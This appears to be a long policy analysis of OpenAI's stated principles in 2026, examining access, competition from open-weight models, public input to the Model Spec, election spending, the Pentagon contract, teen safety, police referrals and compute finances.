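Seger and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could help people with little education, or a poor grasp of the local language, write formal complaints. A tenant with no other help in a dispute with a property company could use AI to write a competent letter that cites the right law. The company already has a lawyer, so it would gain little from AI. The gap between them would narrow even though both use AI.

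That works because a letter only has to be good enough. In other contests, more compute keeps adding to a side's advantage. A trading firm with a thousand times as many AI agents as its rivals may find opportunities before they do, and an attacker with more agents can search more software for flaws. OpenAI's argument is strong only where AI's usefulness levels off as compute grows. That is probably true of much of ordinary life, but it may not be true of the contests that decide who runs an industry or a country.

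Competition among providers also gives users some power, and there was real competition in 2026. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model in September was three points behind the best closed one on a general index and cost 60% as much. Open-weight models lagged closed ones by about four months on average. The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 had fallen roughly 60-fold in 45 months. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, Google had received the most requests for 51 weeks before the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook it on August 3.

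Developers who use OpenRouter can switch between models unusually easily, so they are a poor guide to how ChatGPT's users would behave. But a company that mistreats its customers could still lose them to alternatives that are nearly as good. OpenAI deserves little credit for these alternatives, since eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight.

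Open weights also let people build things that no large provider would bother to sell. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is making speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little or no commercial market. Under the broadcaster's license, the communities that supplied the recordings keep control of them, which a ChatGPT subscription would not let them do.

### The case that it doesn't

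The more people rely on an AI service, the more losing it would harm them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that taking part in society might come to require AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations. Everyone would then have access, but the companies would have more power than they do now because nobody could do without their systems.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, argues that concentrated power does most harm when people can't understand a decision, negotiate their conditions, change providers or have someone review what happened. The existence of a rival product isn't enough to protect them. By this test, someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes is fairly safe because they can easily switch to another chatbot. A small business that has built its ordering and customer service around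 OpenAI's models is more vulnerable, because it would have to rebuild those systems to leave and is too small to negotiate.

Open weights do not solve the problem of unequal access to compute. In the survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla cites, 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure as an obstacle to using open models, more than any other obstacle. Developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a working product than a closed one. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of good tools, which is easier to fix than a lack of money.

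*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that AI could concentrate power even if everyone had excellent access to it. Evidence on whether large pools of capital earn better returns than small ones has been mixed, partly because large organizations struggle to use all the information they have. AI makes that information easier to use, so the paper predicts that size will become an advantage. Investors would then pool their money and hand control of it to a few people or AI agents, whose success would attract still more money.

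*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes more direct ways to concentrate power. Ball worried that AI could free rulers from needing soldiers' cooperation, and the paper adds that someone might seize an automated army through hidden instructions or a cyberattack. A company or country that was briefly ahead in AI might also use its lead to seize unclaimed resources, and so stay ahead for good. Either could happen even if OpenAI provided all the access Altman promises, which makes this the most serious objection to his principle.

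It is also mostly a forecast. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, lists the centralization of power as a risk. One participant argued that this is already happening, because the ten largest companies, now mainly AI companies, make up so much of the S&P 500 share index. But share prices reflect expected profits, which are only loosely related to power over other people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. It also warns that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe.

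### What OpenAI has done about access

OpenAI has a good record of getting its AI into wide use. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, of whom over 100 million paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Roughly eleven users in twelve therefore pay nothing. Bonifacic's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI began allowing unlimited text messages on the free version in August. OpenAI also offered 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced models in July, and in October it began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide.

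Access is still unequal. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest model, in early September, only business customers of its cybersecurity platform could use it. Many paying subscribers had to wait, and Altman apologized, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI had a safety reason to be careful, because it had rated the model as critically capable at hacking. Even so, a large company got the best tool first, and democratization should weaken that pattern.

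OpenAI has done much less to open up development. On August 5, 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* notes were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Earlier that year, after the success of DeepSeek's open models, Altman had admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company kept secret the training data and methods behind its most advanced models.

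These releases did transfer some power. OpenAI acknowledged that once it released the weights, it could not revoke access or add safeguards, even if someone retrained the models to do harm. People who run the models on their own machines also decide who sees their data. In October 2025 the company added open models for classifying harmful content, and around the time of Altman's post it released Privacy Filter, a small model that removes personal details from text. These tools are useful to developers, but they are not substitutes for ChatGPT. OpenAI listed nine releases between July and early November 2026 and presented none of them as open-weight.

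An email from October 1, 2022 gives a reason to be wary of treating OpenAI's open releases as attempts to spread power. In it, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before a rival such as Stability AI did. He thought this would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduces the message, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's motives may have changed by 2025, and users can benefit from a free model whatever the reason for it.

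### What came of public input

OpenAI promised in 2023 to experiment with democratic input. It published the results of one experiment, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries looked at requests on which reasonable people might disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

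The people and the AI model agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the model on data about human preferences. That training may partly explain the agreement, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean the participants would have approved of the Model Spec, which they never saw.

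OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposals. After an internal review, the company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses: all the participants could read English, the company had chosen the requests, and nobody had asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

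This consultation changed some of the rules, but it was not a democratic decision, because OpenAI kept the last word at every stage. Seger and colleagues describe a stronger method, in which a randomly chosen group that resembles the population hears from experts, deliberates and agrees on recommendations. A company could promise in advance to follow those recommendations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how democratic such a process is, and cites early efforts by Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI still says it is investing in collective alignment, but it has not announced a process whose result would bind it.

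### Money in elections

Most democratic decisions about AI will come from elected legislatures, and people close to OpenAI have spent heavily to influence who is elected to them. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), written for The Intercept, traces the money, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the figures. These donations are not OpenAI's own spending, but voters may reasonably see little difference.

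Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If the allegation is true, the nondisclosure is a worse offence against the democratic process than the spending, because voters can't discount a message when they don't know who paid for it.

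The donors must have hoped for better results. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms, and most of what they spent in competitive races backed losing candidates (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The AI groups' biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Voters evidently kept some power of their own. Legislators may still remember what happened to Bores when they consider writing an AI bill, although nobody can say how many votes he lost because of the advertising.

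### The Pentagon contract

OpenAI's February deal with the Pentagon followed a dispute over who should set limits on military AI. Anthropic had refused to make its model Claude available for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hours later the Pentagon accepted conditions from OpenAI that Tom's Hardware calls functionally identical to Anthropic's.

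OpenAI says it has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The passages of the agreement that it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) are narrower. They let the military use OpenAI's systems for all lawful purposes, and rule out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If no rule required human control, that passage alone would not prevent the military from using the systems this way.

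OpenAI relies on technical control to cover the difference. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances monitor their use. OpenAI says weapons would need models running on the device itself, and that it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It also argues that later changes in the law can't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. But the published passages specify a dated version only for the directive on autonomous weapons. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes critics who wondered why the Pentagon would accept terms from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic.

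On March 2 OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government buys from companies. It also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The ban protects "U.S. persons and nationals". ChatGPT has more than three times as many users as the United States has people, so the ban does not cover most users.

The case for letting the government decide is that voters can remove a president but not Altman or Amodei. If a company could forbid lawful military uses, it would be making defence policy without having won an election. OpenAI used this argument when it wrote that AI needs "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process".

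The case for letting labs set limits is that governments can concentrate power too, as Altman and Pachocki acknowledged that June. Laws on surveillance and weapons may also lag behind what AI can do. A supplier's refusal to take part is one of the few checks available before a legislature acts, and a government that punishes the refusal weakens that check. OpenAI seems to have found this argument partly persuasive, since it opposed the supply chain label and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

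Altman's principle that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone does not settle the dispute. The contract came from private talks between one company and one department, and Congress did not vote on it. An elected president oversaw the department, which gives the contract some democratic authority, but less than a law would have and none for people in other countries. OpenAI also kept a veto through its safety systems, so it still set limits of its own.

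### Evidence against the principle

Contests between strong and weak parties would be better evidence of whether Altman is right than ChatGPT's growth, which his critics also expect. AI would have billions of users whether access spread power or left everyone dependent on a few companies. If tenants, patients and small firms began to win more often against large organizations once both sides had AI, that would support Altman. If the results stayed the same, or the large organizations pulled further ahead, access would have made people more capable without giving them more power.

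The four-month gap between open and closed models matters for the same reason. If it grew to two years while the closed models kept improving, users would lose much of their power to leave. The gap between OpenAI's best internal models and the ones it sells may matter more, and outsiders can't measure it. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher. If it kept its best models for that work and sold weaker ones to the public, capability would become more concentrated inside the company even while public access remained wide.

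The clearest test of the promise about decisions is whether one ever goes against OpenAI. A citizens' assembly might want stricter limits on political persuasion than the company does, or a legislature might pass an audit law that OpenAI had lobbied against. If OpenAI accepted the result and did not work to reverse it, Altman could cite a key decision that an AI lab had not made. The public-input experiment could not provide such an example because OpenAI never agreed to be bound by it.

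## How much freedom users get, and who sets the limits

OpenAI itself makes most decisions about what people may do with ChatGPT, and few of them reach a legislature or a citizens' assembly. Altman explains how the company intends to make these decisions under the principle of empowerment.

Altman balances giving users a lot of freedom against a duty to minimize catastrophic, local and "corrosive" harm. The limits start out cautious and loosen as evidence comes in.

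He doesn't say what falls under each kind of harm. An engineered pandemic would be catastrophic, and a stabbing planned with ChatGPT's help would be local. "Corrosive" presumably refers to damage that builds up over millions of conversations, none of them alarming alone, as when people come to depend on a chatbot that flatters them. This kind of harm is the hardest to detect, because no single event reveals it.

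The rule contains two conflicting presumptions. "As much as we reasonably can" suggests that OpenAI needs a reason to restrict users, but caution under uncertainty suggests that users must wait until OpenAI has a reason to let them go ahead. For anything new, caution seems to take priority, since nobody has much evidence yet. The restriction may then persist, because OpenAI can't easily learn how people would use a feature they don't have. Releasing the feature to a small group first is one way to find out.

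Altman doesn't say who judges the evidence or how much is enough, so by default OpenAI decides. He mentions only relaxing constraints, but the rule doesn't stop OpenAI from tightening them when the evidence is bad. Under the adaptability principle, he expects it may have to. Since April, OpenAI's best-known changes to the limits have mostly tightened them.

### The chain of command

OpenAI turns the general rule into instructions in the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024. Instructions to a model can come from OpenAI, a developer who builds an app on the model, or the person using it. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one from the source with more authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a small number of hard rules have the most authority, and most of the rest are defaults that people can change.

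| Kind of instruction | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hard rules | Neither developers nor users | No help with making a bomb |
| A developer's instructions | Generally not the user | A tutoring app gives hints instead of answers |
| User-level defaults | Developers and users, if they ask explicitly | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guidelines | Developers and users, even by implication | Tone and style |

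The hard rules mostly cover catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and lawbreaking, with extra rules for users under 18. Otherwise, OpenAI wants models to be quite permissive. It gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, which the model should write without first asking the user to justify the business. OpenAI leaves adults free to make lawful choices that may be bad for them or their customers. It can't be basing the limits on the number of deaths, because tobacco kills far more people than homemade bombs do.

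OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* called this attitude "intellectual freedom". In March 2026, the company wrote that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason to have few hard rules, but someone still has to choose them, and OpenAI does this internally. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI collects public feedback, but the public does not approve anything.

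### The revision of October 29, 2026

In its October revision, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. Faithfulness to what people intend comes first, followed by minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and taking care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the change because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

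Human agency is the Model Spec value closest to Altman's second principle. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Obedience isn't enough to achieve that, because a model that writes whatever a user requests gives the user freedom but might leave them less able to think for themselves.

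The revised Spec describes a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it later. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI writes that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks "paternalism or worse".

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line. He found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority essentially unchanged. The red lines, which are OpenAI's broadest commitments, had not changed either. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), they included never letting its models facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence.

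OpenAI gave users slightly more control by moving the rule on side effects from the top level of authority down to user level. Suppose a user tells an agent to free up space on a computer, and the quickest way is to delete old backups. By default, the agent should still avoid or mention the deletion, but the user can now explicitly waive the rule. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the change, though when he asked an AI model about it, the answer was that it would make no practical difference.

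OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, including whole sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most rules remain defaults and that OpenAI asked members of the public where they disagreed with the new balance.

The revision relies more on the model's judgment. In March, OpenAI had argued for explicit rules on the grounds that people can't debate the boundaries if the only rule is "be helpful and safe". Users can look up a written rule and complain that the model broke it, but it is much harder for them to complain that the model misjudged their intentions. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

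### Adults and teenagers

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". He defended the plan after an outcry, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. OpenAI meant to launch the feature that December, delayed it twice, and shelved it in March 2026, a month before Altman published the principles.

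The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, describes the problems with the project. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of checking identity documents, but the system misclassified roughly one user in ten in internal tests. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that engineers struggled to filter out. Advisers warned that users might form unhealthy attachments, and one feared a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

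OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. There was still no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had announced looser limits for adults and then withdrawn them. The stated evidence fits Altman's rule well, since the age check often failed and the long-term effects were unknown. But some investors also saw "relatively small upside" in the feature, and the same evidence might have seemed less decisive if the upside had been large.

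OpenAI has tightened the rules for minors. On August 18, 2026 it launched a separate version of the chatbot, which Constantin (2026) describes in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Users who give their age as 13 to 17 get it automatically, as does anyone the age-prediction system classifies as a minor. The model must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers and their parents can also set hours when it is unavailable. OpenAI's head of youth and families said the company wanted to avoid "blurring the line" between a tool and a human relationship.

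Seven weeks later, the child safety group Common Sense Media published its own tests. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the promised guardrails were not working as OpenAI had described. The group found failures in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. A rule the model doesn't follow gives parents a false sense of security. OpenAI had asked for independent audits of teen protections in its June policy agenda, and these results are a good argument for them.

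A teenager whom the age prediction system mistakes for an adult loses protection, and an adult whom it mistakes for a teenager loses freedom. OpenAI could reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and publishing both error rates would show which kind it had chosen to reduce.

### Tumbler Ridge and the police

According to Harvey, OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations and banned the account months before the February 2026 shooting, without telling the police. Altman apologized to the town just before he published the principles. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

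Banning a user does little to protect the people they might attack. The user can no longer plan an attack with ChatGPT, but can use another chatbot or none. Only someone outside OpenAI can visit the user, take away a gun or offer help. However, people tell ChatGPT things they would tell almost nobody else, and some who write about violence are novelists, frightened relatives or people trying to calm down. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop writing, and some will lose a source of help.

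Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that under OpenAI's 2025 policy, human reviewers examined apparent plans to harm others and could report an imminent threat to the police. A conversation can be disturbing enough to justify a ban without showing that an attack is imminent.

Two days after Altman's post, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the company's approach, without mentioning Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI said that it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible" risk to others, and that its criteria are flexible, so a user need not have spelled out a target, a method and a time.

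It is hard to identify users who are planning attacks without also flagging many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users were planning an attack, and an automatic filter caught 99% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 990 people who were planning attacks and about a million who weren't. Reviewers would have to tell them apart, and slightly lowering their threshold for calling the police could send officers to thousands more homes.

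On October 30, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as support.

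One of those reports concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He may have been about to do something terrible, but his lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show whether he was planning violence or writing a story that the chatbot had suggested.

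Privacy on ChatGPT depends heavily on OpenAI's choices. Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the following three months, OpenAI made more than 146 referrals on its own initiative. The two figures measure different things but give an idea of scale. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI filed 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of the year. It has much more room to set its own threshold for reporting threats of violence.

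OpenAI also announced new limits on what ChatGPT will discuss. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent, and everyone will get less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. OpenAI has so far given little evidence to support these changes. It promised a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, but did not commit to publishing referrals by country or error rates for age prediction. Without knowing how many referrals were mistaken, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has now gone too far.

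### Who may use the strongest hacking tools

A request to find a flaw in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker, so OpenAI considers who is asking as well as what they ask. In June it called for policies to expand "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defense, which gives vetted defenders capabilities that other users don't get.

OpenAI partly followed this approach when it released GPT-6 to cybersecurity customers in September and to ChatGPT users in October. Altman's rule recommends starting with narrow access and then widening it, so the release fits the rule if OpenAI learned something between the two stages and was not just following a schedule.

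On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and CyberScoop took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

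The two companies told the US government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards limit what ordinary users can do, including honest cryptographers who test such systems for a living.

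Of the limits OpenAI tightened in 2026, this one has the strongest stated evidence, because the models had already found the weaknesses, but the public can't examine that evidence. In the same statement, the companies defended their research by saying cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That usually works because researchers publish their attacks and others check them. Secrecy is still reasonable for a while, since attackers would get a published method before most organizations had replaced their encryption.

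The restriction will be less necessary once the important systems have moved to the new standards, because a model that can break the old ones will then be much less dangerous. But messages intercepted and stored earlier would remain exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. They did not say what would have to happen before they relaxed the safeguards, which is the part of Altman's rule that users would most want explained.

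### Too permissive or too protective

Critics can object that a company that earns money from use will always find reasons to allow more of it. OpenAI answers in the Spec by committing to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help them. But the Spec also lists keeping OpenAI's "license to operate" as a goal, and Brockman has since made time-discounted revenue the company's guiding measure.

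The erotica plan complicates the commercial objection, because investors were among those who wanted the stricter rule. Giving users more freedom serves OpenAI's commercial interest only until it threatens the company's reputation. OpenAI has a strong motive to prevent a shooting or a scandal involving children, but a weaker one to prevent harms that build up slowly and never make the news, such as emotional dependence. A lonely adult who talks to ChatGPT for hours every day may look like a satisfied customer. The objection is therefore most serious for the harms that Altman calls corrosive.

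The opposite objection is that caution treats adults like children. It is strongest when the main risk falls on the person choosing, as with erotica for a consenting adult. It is much weaker against reporting a planned murder or withholding a method of attacking the world's encryption, because the people at risk never agreed to that risk. The new limits on discussing past attacks are harder to defend. They are meant to stop a few imitators, but they also apply to historians, journalists and survivors who want to understand what happened.

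OpenAI could address some of this by giving vetted researchers fuller access, as it does for cyber defense. That would give the company more say over who counts as trustworthy. Users who disagree with its decisions would need a way to appeal, which Altman's principle doesn't include.

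## Whether buying compute brings shared prosperity

Every answer from ChatGPT uses compute, and most users pay nothing for it. Altman uses part of his third principle, universal prosperity, to defend how OpenAI pays for this. He defends the "weird" spending on compute and data centers, as well as vertical integration, in which OpenAI itself does more of the steps between the chip and the finished product. He attributes both to a belief in a future where "everyone can have an excellent life".

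Altman thinks shared prosperity needs both cheap AI infrastructure and "new economic models". OpenAI is working hard on the infrastructure, which is also its business, but it can only suggest economic models to governments.

### From data centers to shared gains

The argument has four steps, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

| Step | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
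| Investment makes compute cheaper | Data centers that open on time and stay busy, and better chips | Power or chips run short, or customers don't come |
| Cheaper compute makes AI cheaper | Competition that forces providers to lower prices | Providers keep the savings or spend them on bigger models |
| Cheaper AI leads to wide use | Internet access, skills and tasks that AI does well | The best models stay expensive |
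| Wide use leads to widely shared gains | Jobs, ownership or taxes that bring income to people whose work AI replaces | Owners and heavy users get most of the gain |

The evidence is strongest that AI is getting cheaper. Mozilla estimates that the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell 60-fold in 45 months, or by about two thirds every year. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, more than a typical year's fall. Help with writing a letter now costs almost nothing.

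But many customers move to more capable AI over time. A programmer who used to ask a chatbot for a few lines of code may now run an agent for hours, which takes far more compute. The programmer's bill can rise even as the price of each unit of AI falls. The agent does much more, but falling prices for old abilities don't make the newest ones affordable for everyone.

It is also hard to say how much OpenAI's spending contributed to the fall in prices. Chips improved, researchers learned to get the same results from smaller models, and developers of open-weight models undercut the leading laboratories. Most of this would probably have happened even if OpenAI had built fewer data centers. When compute is scarce, more data centers give providers less reason to raise prices or ration access. So OpenAI's spending may matter more for how many people can use AI at once than for the price of a given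 ability.

Vertical integration could lower costs too. If OpenAI designs a chip itself, it avoids paying another company's profit margin on the design and can fit the chip to its models. Users benefit only if OpenAI passes on the saving. For now, OpenAI depends heavily on other companies for compute, as its contracts show.

### What OpenAI has promised to spend

Estimates of OpenAI's compute spending differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they cover different things. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centers by 2033. Stan (2026) reported that OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July. Hess (2026) reported a smaller increase that month, from $600 billion to $750 billion by 2030.

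Signed contracts are a more reliable guide than targets. An investors' tracker in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put the face value of OpenAI's contracts at $730.4 billion in November. That total includes upper limits that the company may never reach.

OpenAI doesn't owe all this money today, because the costs arise as suppliers deliver the capacity. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, put its largest deals at about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, mostly over five to eight years. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports his estimate that the disclosed deals would cost $614 billion by 2030 if everything went to plan, and that costs would peak at $184 billion in 2031. Delays and cancellations would lower the total.

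How easily OpenAI could cancel its compute contracts is an important unknown. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of them. Anthropic described its own terms in the filings for its stock market listing, and OpenAI will presumably have to do the same before it sells shares to the public.

OpenAI's revenue is much smaller. At the end of November it was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Such "annualized" figures extend the revenue of a short period, such as a month, to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates them. Press reports in October had put its revenue near $70 billion, so these numbers should be treated with some caution.

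OpenAI expected revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and hoped for $105 billion in 2027, according to 中财网's *OpenAI IPO前弃用户指标 全力以收入为北极星* (2026). It also expected to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it took in. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at the 2026 rate, but its compute payments are due to grow. To cover those payments at the peak Moerdler expects in 2031, OpenAI would need nearly four times its November revenue, before it paid for staff or anything else.

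It therefore depends on investors. In the autumn, after weaker interest than it expected, OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it now plans to go public in the first half of 2027 instead of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that the company had secured about $11 billion by early November and planned to approach wealthy families and individuals for more.

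Mawson cites a report that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had earlier wanted the company's finances to be more stable before it went public, given how much compute it had agreed to buy.

Suppliers share the risk. Oracle raised $20 billion and then announced that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This presumably means that Oracle has the money to build the data centers, but it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will have the money to rent them.

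### Who keeps the gain when prices fall

Cheap AI can help a great many people and still leave its provider in financial trouble. In an illustrative example, customers buy 100 units of AI work at $10 each, and each unit costs the provider $8. The price then falls tenfold, to $1, and use rises twentyfold, to 2,000 units. The provider's revenue doubles from $1,000 to $2,000, but it makes a profit only if its cost per unit has fallen below $1.

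| | Before | After, if unit costs fall 5-fold | After, if they fall 10-fold | After, if they fall 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one unit | $8 | $1.60 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total cost | $800 | $3,200 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Profit or loss | $200 | −$1,200 | $400 | $1,200 |

Customers gain the same amount in all three cases because they pay the same price. They save $900 on the 100 units they were already buying. They also buy 1,900 more, each worth at least $1 to them, or they wouldn't have bought it, so their gain is at least $900 and probably several times that. This is the best argument for Altman's principle, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

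If unit costs fall only fivefold, the provider sells below cost, and every extra customer adds to its losses. Investors then pay part of the customers' bills, but eventually the provider has to cut costs, raise prices or find another source of money, such as advertising. OpenAI is trying all of these except a general price rise.

If costs fall tenfold, the provider's $400 profit is a fifth of its revenue. Microsoft takes a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, up to a total cap, so a provider with the same arrangement would have no profit left. The $1,600 of costs would go to chipmakers, builders, landlords and power companies, which would receive twice as much as before. These suppliers could gain a lot from AI even if the company selling it never made a profit.

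If costs fall twentyfold, the provider could afford to charge less than $1. Competition from several good rivals would force it to do so, and customers would get most of the saving. If rivals dropped out because they couldn't finance data centers, the provider could keep the $1,200.

The example treats all customers alike, so it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is how the gains are divided among them. A company that replaces its customer service staff with AI is a customer, and the wages it saves count as a gain. A worker who loses a $40,000 job also gets cheaper AI, but is very unlikely to benefit enough from it to make up for the lost pay. For the gains to be widely shared, that worker has to find other work or another source of income.

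### What OpenAI means by "new economic models"

In its June policy agenda, OpenAI made the phrase somewhat more specific by listing policies that would have quite different effects: portable benefits, "tax modernization", public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets.

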